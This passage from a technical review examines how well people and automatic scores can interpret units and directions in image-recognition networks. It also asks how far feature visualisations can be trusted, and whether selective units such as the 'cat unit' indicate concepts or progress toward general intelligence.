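(The paper's abstract gives 68% for the optimised images.)

People who had seen no pictures of the unit were right 60% of the time, presumably because most units that respond strongly to a photograph respond to its main subject. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible would score 63%, as would always choosing the copy whose covered patch had less contrast. People shown optimised images scored seven percentage points higher than people shown no pictures and four points higher than either rule would, but no higher than people shown photographs.

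This is direct evidence against the claimed advantage of optimised images, at least for people who look at them for a few seconds. But the test is coarse, because a square of that size covers about a sixth of a standard 224-by-224 image. It would often hide a dog's eye along with much of its face, so the task can't show whether someone knows which of the two the unit responds to. Accuracy varied a lot between units. People did well on one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but scored close to chance on many others. They tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects.

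### Do larger networks have clearer units?

If units respond to several things because a network has too few units, larger networks might have units that are easier to interpret. To test this, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used the easy forced-choice task to compare nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, a 2022 convolutional network with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million images and others from 400 million. The researchers chose 767 units at random, about 85 per network, and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. Of those responses, 76,000 passed their quality checks.

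People scored around 80% for every network when the references were photographs. They did no better on networks with more weights or more training images. Their scores were slightly lower for the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than for GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. In every network tested with both photographs and optimised images, people scored higher with photographs.

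The comparison assumes that guessing gives the same score for every network, which the control by Colin and colleagues disproved. ResNet-50 originally scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but their chance levels were 60.0% and 53.6%. ResNet-50 therefore scored 23 points above chance and ViT-B/32 about 26, which reverses their ranking.

The reversal depends on how one corrects for chance. ResNet-50 gained 23 of the 40 points possible above its chance level (57.5%), and ViT-B/32 gained 26.4 of 46.4 (56.9%), so by this measure the two networks are nearly equal. The data don't support ranking either one above the other, and nobody has measured the chance levels of the other seven networks.

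Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would cost about $25,000, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program. It uses DreamSim, a network that learned from human judgements to rate how similar two images are. For each of the two photographs *q*, the program computes

*d*(*q*) = average similarity to the strongly exciting images − average similarity to the weakly exciting images

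and converts the difference between the right photograph *q*₊ and the wrong one *q*₋ into a probability of choosing correctly:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^{−α(*d*(*q*₊) − *d*(*q*₋))})

The constant α brings the results into the range of human scores. If *d* is 0.2 for the right photograph and −0.1 for the wrong one, and α is 5, then *p* is 82%. A unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 trials.

The scores correlate with human scores at 0.80 for single units. A perfect method would reach only about 0.82, because each unit's human score comes from about 30 responses and is noisy. The researchers also took the units not yet tested on people in each of two networks, picked the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and tested them on 236 new participants. The participants found the high-scoring units easier than random units and the low-scoring ones harder.

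The program then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. Networks that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to score lower, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. Most of the difference between networks came from their least interpretable units. Wider layers tended to score higher, as one would expect if units each represent several features when a layer has too few units, but wider layers may also differ in other ways.

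A ResNet-50 showed the same trade-off during training. Its average score jumped to about 0.93 in the first epoch, then declined while its accuracy kept rising. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, a lower score needn't mean that a unit responds to unrelated things. The images that excite a detector for a particular arrangement of parts may be less obviously alike than those that excite a detector for the colour blue.

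The program's success also casts some doubt on the human scores. It compares images only for overall similarity, without modelling what the unit responds to, yet it predicts people's scores almost as well as the noise allows. People may therefore also solve many trials by judging overall resemblance. Even the untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because its random units depended heavily on colour.

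### Units against directions

These experiments assumed that a network's features lie in single units. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) used the forced-choice task to compare units with directions. They found the directions by non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a layer's activations as sums of a few directions, without subtracting any. They considered this method more stable than a sparse autoencoder.

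For each of 80 units per network, the researchers took the 300 photographs that activated the unit most and computed ten directions from the layer's activations on those photographs. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest. This paired each unit with a direction in the same layer that responded to many of the same images. The chosen directions affected the network's answers at least as much as the units did, according to a gradient-based estimate.

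The researchers had also noticed the problem of elimination, and in two of their three experiments they chose weakly exciting images from the same or related categories as the strongly exciting ones. If the strongly exciting images showed fish, for example, the weakly exciting ones would show fish or other animals too. Altogether, 392 people passed the checks:

| Experiment | Units | Directions |
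|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did better with directions than with units in every experiment, and in the two experiments with matched categories, they scored higher on directions from deeper layers. They scored about the same on ResNet-50 and VGG16 when judging units, but higher on ResNet-50 when judging directions. ResNet-50's directions were spread over more units, as expected if it has more superposition. Comparing networks by their units may therefore underrate those that store clear features across many units.

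However, the procedure favours directions somewhat. If a unit responds to cats and cars, the chosen direction will probably represent whichever is more common among the unit's top images. People then find the direction easier to predict without learning anything about the unit's other response. Colin and colleagues also judged that matching the categories had only partly prevented elimination. The method of finding directions matters too. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel applied their automatic score to two kinds of sparse autoencoder and found no systematic improvement over the original units.

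### Where does it respond, and what is it?

Colin and colleagues (2026) replaced the forced choice between photographs with tasks that asked people to point at a feature or describe it. Participants therefore could not find the answer by ruling out a wrong photograph.

The researchers compared six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained on labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, trained on huge collections of images for general use: DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and the related SigLIP. The features were directions from sparse autoencoders trained on each network's last layer, so the experiment did not directly test the networks' units. For each of 559 photographs, the researchers selected the three directions that contributed most to the network's classification.

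Participants saw a MACO image of the feature, nine photographs that strongly excite it, and heat maps of where it responds in each. In the first task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. The score depends on *p*, the share of pixels with a lower value on the new photograph's heat map than the clicked one, and on *m*, the same share for the map's mean value:

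score = 0.5 *p*/*m* if *p* is below *m*

score = 0.5 + 0.5 (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) otherwise

If the mean is higher than 70% of the pixels, a click at the 85th percentile scores 0.75 and one at the 35th scores 0.25. Random clicks would then average 0.40, not the 0.5 that Colin and colleagues call the chance level, because 70% of them would fall below the mean and average 0.25, and the rest would average 0.75.

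In the second task, people described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A CLIP model measured how well the description fitted the parts of the nine photographs that excited the feature most. On this measure, called plausibility, descriptions of other features score 0.19 on average. A language model measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people:

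| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location (%) | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models did worse on location, plausibility and agreement than ViT-B, a network of similar size trained on labelled photographs. People were most confident about DINOv2, even though they located its features worst and agreed least about what those features were, so confidence is evidently a poor guide to whether someone has understood a feature.

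ViT-B's lead is fairly robust. ViT-B still ranked first for location when the researchers produced the heat maps by another method, although ViT-S then fell behind DINOv3 and CLIP. The choice of autoencoder could also have introduced error. When Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each network, only half of CLIP's directions reappeared, compared with 84% of DINOv2's. But counting only the directions that reappeared changed the location scores by at most about three points, and both networks trained on labelled photographs stayed ahead.

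The location task also has a shortcut. The selected features are those that matter most for classifying a photograph, so many of them probably respond to its main object, and a person who always clicked on that object would often be right. The occlusion experiment showed how well this kind of guessing can work, and the score doesn't correct for guessing.

### What makes a feature easier to understand

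Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between their three measures and how well the networks classify images, divide them into regions or group the parts of an object. But with six networks, a correlation is significant only if its magnitude exceeds about 0.8. The correlations were between −0.48 and −0.60 for classification accuracy and between −0.54 and −0.77 for dividing images into regions. Those for classification accuracy were about the same as the automatic score's correlation with it over 835 networks. The study therefore gives no sign that better networks have clearer features, but it can't rule out a moderate trade-off between performance and clarity.

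Two properties did predict the scores. The first is locality, which describes how far a feature's response is concentrated in a small part of the image. For a heat map *x* with *n* pixels, Colin and colleagues measured it as

*H* = (√*n* − ‖*x*‖₁/‖*x*‖₂) / (√*n* − 1)

where ‖*x*‖₁ is the sum of the values and ‖*x*‖₂ the square root of the sum of their squares. On a map of four pixels, *H* is 1 if only one pixel is active, 0.59 if two are equally active and 0 if all four are. Average locality correlated with location scores at 0.91, plausibility at 0.99 and agreement at 0.82. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 for location. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, report nearly identical ImageNet accuracy for the two, 83.9% and 84%, so the clearer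 features don't seem to have made DINOv3 a worse classifier.

The second property is agreement with people about broad categories. In an odd-one-out test, people see pictures of three quite different things and choose the one least like the other two. The networks made the same choice as people in 41% to 51% of cases, where guessing would give 33%. Networks that agreed with people more often also had clearer features, with correlations of about 0.85 for all three measures. On a second set of these judgements, the correlations were between 0.6 and 0.71 and not significant. Agreement about fine visual differences did not predict how clear a network's features were, perhaps because all six networks scored between 83% and 88% on it.

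The result for locality is the stronger of the two, but it comes from comparing averages for whole networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had expected single units with a clearly localised peak of activation to be easier to understand, but found no reliable relationship in their 2023 data. Their networks and task were different, so locality may matter for some kinds of feature and not others. Locality may also be correlated with something else that distinguishes these six networks.

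### From predicting a unit to understanding a network

A person can predict a unit's activation using any description that fits the photographs that excite it. Someone who believed that the lawn-mower unit from an earlier section responds to grass would do well in a forced-choice task, because most photographs of lawn mowers show grass. The occlusion task comes closest to separating what a unit responds to from what often appears with it, and feature visualisations helped people only a little on that task.

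Failed predictions are also hard to interpret, because a unit may have a describable role even if participants can't predict its responses. Participants looked at a few images for several seconds, whereas Cammarata and colleagues spent months studying the curve detectors and also used drawn stimuli and the weights as evidence.

Even perfect predictions of every unit would not show how later layers use the activations. Colin and colleagues partly address this by testing directions that affect the network's answer, but their participants predict the direction's response rather than the answer. Errors also become more likely when an answer depends on many units. Bau and colleagues found that one network needed about 20 units to recognise ski resorts. If a person could predict each of 20 units correctly 80% of the time, and the errors were independent, they would predict all 20 correctly for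 about 1% of photographs.

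## When optimised images can be relied on

An optimised image can help someone predict a unit's responses correctly and still be misleading in other ways. The network may process it quite differently from photographs, and it shows only what activates the unit most strongly. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) compared how an ordinary, unaltered network processes optimised images and photographs, and proved how little a unit's maximum can guarantee about its other responses.

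### Comparing paths through the network

Geirhos and colleagues used the method of Olah and colleagues to optimise images for the category units in the last layer of InceptionV1. A good image for the "cat" unit should also excite the earlier units that photographs of cats excite, such as any that detect paws.

To test this, they recorded all the activations in a layer for two images and calculated the rank correlation between them. It is 1 if both images put the activations in the same order from lowest to highest, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They averaged it over pairs of photographs from the same category (*r*_same), pairs from different categories (*r*_diff), and pairs of an optimised image and a photograph of its category (*r*_opt). The score for a layer is

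(*r*_opt − *r*_diff) / (*r*_same − *r*_diff)

For example, if the three correlations are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.21, the score is 0.01/0.10, or 0.1. The score is 1 when optimised images resemble photographs of their category as much as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 when the optimised images resemble those photographs no more than photographs of something else do.

The score stayed near 0 for the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In most layers, then, an image optimised for "cat" was no more similar to photographs of cats than a photograph of a pizza would be. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. A sound method could score low in the earliest layers, because an optimised image of a cat may have unusual colours and edges, but it should score close to 1 in the later layers, where units are supposed to detect parts and objects. The full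 comparison would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the researchers used ten random categories, ten optimised images for each, and a sample of the possible pairs.

To check whether any unfamiliar image would fail this test, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the baselines with photographs from two other collections, one of which contains only things outside ImageNet's categories. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same thing from these collections still resembled each other much more than optimised images resembled photographs. Unfamiliar content therefore probably doesn't explain why optimised images fail, although they may be more unfamiliar to the network than any photograph.

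The position of objects could explain some of the difference. The test compares activations position by position, and the first layer alone has 802,816 activations. An image covered in many small dog heads would match a photograph of one large dog head poorly, even if both excited the same channels. Later layers have fewer positions, which may contribute to the rise in the score. Averaging each channel over positions before comparing images would show how much position matters.

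Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. Their evidence supports this for one method and the category units of one network. It is less relevant to hidden units such as the curve detectors, whose responses to drawings and photographs largely agreed with their optimised images.

### Later tests

*Feature Accentuation* repeated the comparison, and ordinary optimised images failed again. Its own method starts from a photograph *x*₀ and maximises

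*h*(*x*) − λ‖*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*₀)‖

where *g* gives the activations in an earlier layer. With a moderate λ, the resulting images correlated with photographs of their category even more than those photographs did with each other. The method partly builds in this success, because the penalty keeps the activations close to those of a real photograph.

An image can pass the test and still be a poor explanation. When the researchers accentuated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, the result wrongly suggested that the network had seen something bus-like in the iguana. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects only grass. A realistic image of a cow on grass could pass their test but suggest that the unit detects cows.

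A simpler test is whether the network recognises the images optimised for it. According to Görgün and colleagues, the ResNet-50 that failed to recognise most of its MACO images recognised 99.9% of its VITAL images and 100% of those from an older method, DeepInversion. However, CLIP recognised only 30% of the DeepInversion images, so a network can recognise an image made for it even when the image doesn't clearly show the category.

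*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes an extreme example, in which a method makes sparse changes to a white canvas until a network represents it much as it represents a chosen target, although people see no resemblance. Gradually blending a real picture of the target into the canvas often made the similarity drop sharply before it recovered. The similarity should have risen steadily if the marks were a faint version of the target, so the drop suggests that the two images reach similar representations in different ways.

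Other results are more favourable. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) used data to find directions for concepts in a layer, then ran activation maximisation for each concept and measured how the layer's activations changed. For about 90% of the directions, the change had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the direction found from data. Unrelated directions in a large layer would usually have a similarity close to zero. Optimisation therefore changed the layer's activations in roughly the expected way, although it could still have done so through unusual activations in earlier layers.

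Synthetic images can produce normal responses. *CoSy* (2024) found that realistic generated images activated category units about as strongly as photographs. But it compared only the final activations, which can be high for very different reasons.

### What the extremes leave open

Even if the network processed optimised images normally, they would show only the extremes of a unit's response. Geirhos and colleagues treat a unit as a function *f* that turns an image into a number between 0 and 1. They ask what an observer could infer about *f* from knowing exactly its highest and lowest values and an image that produces each. A real observer may know less, since a search for these images may stop at a local maximum.

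The observer then has to predict the unit's activation for another image. They can predict an exact value, an approximate value, or only whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

Suppose an image has a single pixel with brightness *x*. Unit A outputs 0 up to *x* = 0.5 and then rises in a straight line to 1. Unit B rises in a straight line to 1 at *x* = 0.5 and then stays there:

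| Brightness | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Unit B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A black pixel gives both units their minimum and a white pixel gives both their maximum, but they differ at every brightness in between. Each unit also reaches an extreme elsewhere because it is flat over half its range, but a very slight slope there would prevent this. For a mid-grey pixel, a prediction of 0 is right for unit A and as wrong as possible for unit B. A prediction of 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 for both, which is the smallest possible worst-case error. The observer could have made that prediction without seeing either image, by taking the midpoint between the two activations.

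Geirhos and colleagues proved that this problem is general. For any unit and any rule for making predictions, there is another possible unit with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image. The rule can't reliably judge which extreme is closer either. Only strong knowledge about the unit helps:

| What the observer knows about the unit | Do the extremes guarantee a useful prediction? |
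|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it belongs to a neural network | No |
| Its activation never falls as the inputs rise | No |
| It is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards | No, the error can still be a quarter of the range |
| Its activation changes no faster than a known rate *L* | Only if *L* is small |
| It is a linear function of several pixels | Not always |
| It is a linear function of one pixel, or constant | Yes |

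A limit *L* on the rate of change means |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*z*)| ≤ *L*|*x* − *z*| for any two images *x* and *z*. In the example, *L* = 2 allows both units. With *L* = 1.5, the activation for the mid-grey pixel must lie between 0.25 and 0.75. With *L* = 1, only a straight line from 0 to 1 is possible, so the observer can predict every activation exactly.

The edge detector from the first section shows why the surprising result for linear functions holds. The detector responds most strongly to a bright left pixel beside a dark right one. That image also maximises a unit that depends only on the brightness of the left pixel and a unit that depends only on the darkness of the right pixel. If both pixels are white, the unit for left brightness is at its maximum and the unit for right darkness is at its minimum.

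This ambiguity arises because each pixel has a fixed range. If the only limit were on the norm of the whole image, as in Erhan and colleagues' original method, each unit's best image would be a scaled copy of its weights, so the three units would have different images. Geirhos and colleagues accept that regularisation could have a similar effect for linear functions, so a regulariser can make an image more informative as well as more natural.

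### Guarantees and useful guides

The proof shows that a unit's extremes cannot guarantee a correct prediction, because another unit with the same extremes could always exist. It does not show that such units are common in networks trained on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily produce, but they do not establish how often it does.

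One part of the proof by Geirhos and colleagues covers networks that fit their training data as well as possible. To produce the counterexamples, they chose image data in which every combination of pixel values was equally likely. Nearly all such images look like television static, so the proof reveals little about what a network would learn from photographs.

Experiments can measure what the theory leaves open. In the forced-choice task of Borowski and colleagues, people who saw optimised images did much better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues consider this consistent with the theory, because relying on the images would fail for other units with the same images, and an observer cannot know in advance which kind of unit they are viewing. But relying on them is still useful if such units are rare in trained networks. People did far worse on photographs with less extreme activations. The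 theory predicts difficulty there, since units A and B differ only between their extremes.

Researchers can also collect more information than the theory allows. In the example, measuring the response to one mid-grey pixel would distinguish unit A from unit B. More top-activating photographs would not guarantee this, because two functions can share five or ten peaks and still differ elsewhere. Images from the middle of the range are more useful, and the method of Zhou, Luo and colleagues can produce them with a moderate target for the average activation. In a two-dimensional toy example, a small increase in this target changed the distribution roughly half to three quarters as much as when they kept only points above a cut-off.

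Geirhos and colleagues say that feature visualisation is still useful for analysing hidden representations. They recommend using it for exploration rather than confirmation, and always alongside other methods. The study of curve detectors followed this approach. Networks from untrusted sources call for more caution, because a developer could have altered them so that their visualisations no longer match their behaviour.

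### Networks that are easier to visualise

The theory suggests that simpler units are easier to understand. In a preliminary test, Geirhos and colleagues took 84 units from InceptionV1 whose responses people had already tried to predict in a forced-choice experiment. For each unit, they started gradient ascent from the 20 photographs that activated it most and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction between steps. People did better on units whose gradient turned less at the start (a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and accuracy), but their accuracy was not related to how far the whole path deviated from a straight line.

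Training can also make networks easier to visualise. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used adversarial training, which searches for a small change to each photograph that makes the network's error as large as possible, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered photograph.

In a ResNet-50 trained this way, gradient ascent without a regulariser produced recognisable patterns for units in the layer before the output. Each unit's pattern was the same for different starting images and also appeared in the photographs that activated the unit most. Since the search used no prior about natural images, the patterns must have come from the network. The same search on an ordinary ResNet-50 mostly produced meaningless images.

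Another experiment suggests why. Engstrom and colleagues could alter a photograph imperceptibly so that its representation in the ordinary network almost matched that of a completely different photograph. Doing this in the adversarially trained network required large changes that made the two photographs look alike. Fewer images could therefore excite a unit in that network without showing what the unit normally detects.

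A more direct approach is to limit how fast the output can change. In *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) trained networks whose output can never change by more than the image does (*L* = 1). Their optimised images for categories such as goldfish and butterfly were easy to recognise, while those from an ordinary ResNet-50 were noisy. But the restricted network classified only 67% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 75% for the ordinary one. Doubling the restricted network's size raised its accuracy to 70%. Training also took three to six times as long.

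Even *L* = 1 may be too weak for the theoretical guarantee. Suppose a unit's two extreme images are 100 units of distance apart and their activations differ by 10. The activation could then rise by the full 10 within any tenth of the path between them, so we could infer little from the extremes about the images along the way. The clearer pictures probably come from better gradients rather than from this guarantee. Serrurier and colleagues proved that, for an ideally trained network with two categories, the gradient points towards the nearest image at which the network's answer changes.

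Both kinds of training change what the network learns, so their clearer images cannot simply stand in for images of an ordinary network's units.

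## Units as a measure of progress toward general intelligence

Some people have taken units for cats or Spider-Man as signs that machines are approaching general intelligence, the ability to handle the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can. Hardly anyone has spelled out the reasoning, but it seems to go like this:

1. The pictures for a unit all show one thing, so the unit responds selectively to that thing.
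2. A unit that responds selectively to a thing represents the concept of it.
3. A network that has formed such concepts is capable of abstraction.
4. Abstraction is central to general intelligence, so the network is a step towards it.

### The reception of the cat unit

Google announced the cat unit in a blog post by two leaders of the project, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.* (Dean and Ng, 2012). They informally described the experiment as showing YouTube videos to a small "newborn brain" to see what it would learn, and wrote that the network had "discovered" what a cat looked like. Dean went further in an interview for the New York Times article *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat?* (Markoff, 2012; reprinted in the Taipei Times, 2012), saying, "It basically invented the concept of a cat." The article also compared the unit to the "grandmother neurons"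 that neuroscientists had discussed.

Dean added that there were probably other units for side views of cats. If so, the famous unit detected cats seen from the front, and any concept of a cat was spread over several units. Dean also told Slate (*In Artificial Intelligence Breakthrough, Google Computers Teach Themselves To Spot Cats*) that the network had learned many concepts with little meaning for people, such as "tool-like objects oriented at 30 degrees", which included spatulas and needle-nose pliers. Only the cat unit made headlines, although the same training produced both kinds of unit.

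Some were less impressed. Slate repeated a joke that Google was training its computers to pass the "Purring Test". Andrew Ng told Markoff that comparing the network's parameters to synapses was a "loose and frankly awful analogy". Ng would have been glad if running existing algorithms on a larger scale were enough, but he suspected that researchers didn't yet have the right algorithm.

Even the comparisons of size were very rough. The researchers wrote that the human visual cortex was a million times larger than their network, which had a billion connections. That would give the visual cortex a quadrillion connections, ten times as many as Dean and Ng estimated for the entire brain.

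Dean himself was optimistic mainly because the experiment had shown that more computing power and data improved results, and both would keep growing. Dean and Ng reported a 70% relative improvement over the previous best result on a standard image-classification test. The network reached 15.8% accuracy, which implies a previous best of about 9.3%. It reached 13.6% without the unlabelled training that produced the cat unit, so about two thirds of the improvement did not depend on that training.

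### Percepts and concepts

Five years later, in *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet*, Sarah Constantin (2017) doubted that deep networks could learn concepts. Constantin argued against people who expected larger versions of existing systems to reach general intelligence soon, and thought that if general intelligence came within the next hundred years or so, it would come from a conceptual breakthrough.

The argument starts from general statements such as "all men are mortal". To learn one from data, a system must first determine what counts as a man. If the data are 64 by 64 pixel images, it could group images that resemble each other, and Constantin calls such a group a percept. A percept depends on the format of the data, so it might not apply to 128 by 128 pixel images from a new camera, whereas a concept would still pick out the same men.

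Nobody knew how to build such concepts into probabilistic models. Constantin regarded neural networks as simplified probabilistic models, so she saw little reason to expect more from them, though she allowed that the simplification might make the problem easier. Anyone who expected general intelligence from existing methods had to believe that networks would learn concepts on their own, without anyone understanding how. To Constantin, this seemed as unlikely as accidentally finding a cure for cancer in a mass of biological data. She didn't think the success of image recognition contradicted her view, because researchers had built their knowledge of vision into convolutional networks.

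One reader objected that the essay offered little evidence, and asked what the world would look like if networks did learn concepts by themselves. The reader pointed to an image generator in which moving along one direction added glasses to a face without changing the rest of the face. The reader also cited a network trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single unit tracked whether the review was positive. A second reader was unimpressed by that unit, since a review's sentiment obviously helps to predict its text. The first reader also wanted people to agree in advance on problems whose solution would count as concept learning, so that they couldn't redefine "concept" after every success.

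That worry was justified, because Constantin's definition makes it very hard for any unit to count as evidence. She defines a percept as a cluster of data points that are similar by some measure. A unit's activation is such a measure, so whatever a unit detects is a percept, even Spider-Man in photographs, comics and writing. If "similar" instead means similar pixel by pixel, the Spider-Man unit clearly detects more than a percept. Neither reading addresses Constantin's main concern, which was the use of categories in general statements. For example, a unit that is active for every spider does not encode the statement that all spiders have eight legs.

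A forum user who shared the study by Goh and colleagues in 2021 found CLIP's units "scarily close" to a network that understands abstract concepts, and thus to general intelligence. The user added that the finding should not be very surprising after OpenAI's GPT-3, which generates text, and DALL-E, which generates pictures.

### From a selective unit to a concept

Earlier sections showed that pictures are often weak evidence that a unit is selective. Even perfect selectivity does not establish what the unit represents. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, gives the example of a unit that responds wherever people see an aeroplane, though the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. If every aeroplane in the photographs fits that description and nothing else does, we cannot tell from the photographs which of the two the unit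 represents.

Räz also distinguishes the extension of a concept, the set of things it applies to, from its meaning, which includes what follows from it. A cat, for example, is an animal and usually has fur and four legs. A unit could be active for all cats and nothing else even if the network encoded none of this. Räz sees some evidence that networks learn relations between concepts. Networks trained to recognise scenes developed aeroplane detectors, apparently because aeroplanes help to identify airfields and hangars.

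Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for saying that a part of a network represents a concept:

- **Coactivation:** the part is active when the network processes instances of the concept.
- **Functional role:** removing or manipulating the part takes away or changes the role that the concept plays in the network's predictions.

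The second condition comes from the idea that having a concept means being able to use it. A child has learned addition if she can solve new sums, though she may have learned it only partly, for instance if she fails on negative numbers.

Freiesleben thinks that networks probably learn both human concepts and others that people don't use. A network that tells sweaters from shoes could rely on their shapes, pleats and shoelaces, a texture that people ignore, or the backgrounds in its training photographs. Networks trained on one task can be adapted to another, which suggests that they learn more than accidents of one dataset. Adversarial examples suggest that they also rely on patterns people would not use.

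Freiesleben finds very little evidence that networks store human concepts in single units. Even the best units from Network Dissection overlapped with their concept by only about 30%, and a ResNet had up to 37 units labelled "airplane". Removing one unit usually had a modest effect even on the class it affected most. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 would probably do little harm.

This last inference is doubtful. In the experiment with ski resorts, removing 20 units left a VGG almost unable to recognise them. This shows that removing a group of units can do far more damage than the effects of removing single units suggest, although it doesn't show what removing the aeroplane units would do, because the 20 were chosen for the damage they caused. Freiesleben's definition is also easier to meet than his conclusion suggests. Removing the waterfall unit described earlier lowered an AlexNet's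 accuracy on waterfalls by 50 percentage points, which surely changes the role that waterfalls play in its predictions.

So a few units may meet both conditions to some degree. The Spider-Man unit isn't yet among them, because Goh and colleagues documented what activates it but not how removing it would impair CLIP.

### Abstraction without special units

In *Empiricism without Magic*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2018) makes a stronger case that convolutional networks are capable of abstraction, without relying on single units. Buckner starts from an old puzzle about triangles. John Locke held that people form a general idea of a triangle from particular ones, and that this idea must be neither equilateral nor scalene but "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley ridiculed this because nobody can picture such a triangle. Berkeley and David Hume proposed that people think of particular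 triangles and let them stand for the rest, but this doesn't explain how people choose suitable examples.

Buckner's answer is "transformational abstraction". Each stage of a network converts its input into a form more tolerant of "nuisance variation", meaning differences in size, position or angle that don't matter for the category. After enough stages, a narrow triangle and a wide one produce similar activation patterns, although no picture combines their properties. Buckner argues that reversing the process, from abstract pattern to picture, can supply the examples that Berkeley and Hume needed.

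This process does not need a triangle unit. It could work equally well in the networks that Leavitt and Morcos trained to have little class selectivity, as long as different triangles produce similar patterns across many units. Good recognition of new photographs is evidence of such abstraction, and finding a selective unit adds little to that evidence. Buckner's most striking evidence also comes from performance. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined convolutional networks with a search through possible moves. Without the search, it still won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong program that simulated more than 100,000 games per turn.

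Buckner claims that convolutional networks model one crucial component of intelligence, and that general intelligence may need others. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had made a stronger claim in 1991, when he complained that no program could find arbitrary chairs in arbitrary images and called the abstraction this requires "the essence of intelligence". Buckner notes that by 2012 chairs were a routine category in photograph-labelling competitions. If Brooks had been right, the winning networks would have had the essence of intelligence, even though they could do little except label photographs.

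### Olah's curve

Units could still be a useful gauge of progress if they became clearer as a network became more capable, whatever the reason. Evan Hubinger (2019) reports a theory of this kind in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a post written after long exchanges with Olah, who led much of the work on InceptionV1. Hubinger stresses that the post is a personal interpretation of Olah's views.

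The theory is a curve that plots how interpretable models are against how strong they are. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret. Somewhat stronger models are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. With more capacity, the concepts become crisper. Olah's example was that InceptionV1 is more interpretable than AlexNet. Around human-level performance, the trend reverses because models start to use concepts that are still crisp but alien to people.

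Olah used the curve to argue that tools for inspecting networks could remain useful up to general intelligence. Even if the curve were correct, it would be a poor gauge of progress. Interpretability falls, rises and falls again as models get stronger, so a weak model, a stronger one and one beyond human level could all have the same moderate level of interpretability. Researchers would therefore need to know roughly how strong a model was before they could infer anything about its strength from its units.

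Olah later played down the curve in a comment on *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, a forum post about the curve's confusing middle part. He had drawn it for a talk in about 2017 to show a vague intuition that might or might not be true, based on informal impressions of a few image networks. He found a network for handwritten digits easy to understand with no hidden layer and very hard with one. He found larger convolutional networks for small images perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 easier still.

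In the same comment, Olah listed several possible explanations:

- Weak models may be unable to express the right concepts and use complicated mixtures of poor rules instead. This was the original idea.
- The data may matter more than the model. ImageNet is harder to memorise than small datasets, so networks trained on it may learn fewer features that fit only particular images.
- Larger models may have less superposition, because they have more units for their features.
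- These causes may interact. Features that fit only a few particular images are rarely active, which makes them easy to pack into superposition.
- The pattern may be peculiar to vision networks, or to the ones Olah happened to study.

Olah suspected a mixture of these explanations. Only the first links clear units directly to better concepts. If the second is right, training the same network design on more varied photographs could make its units clearer.

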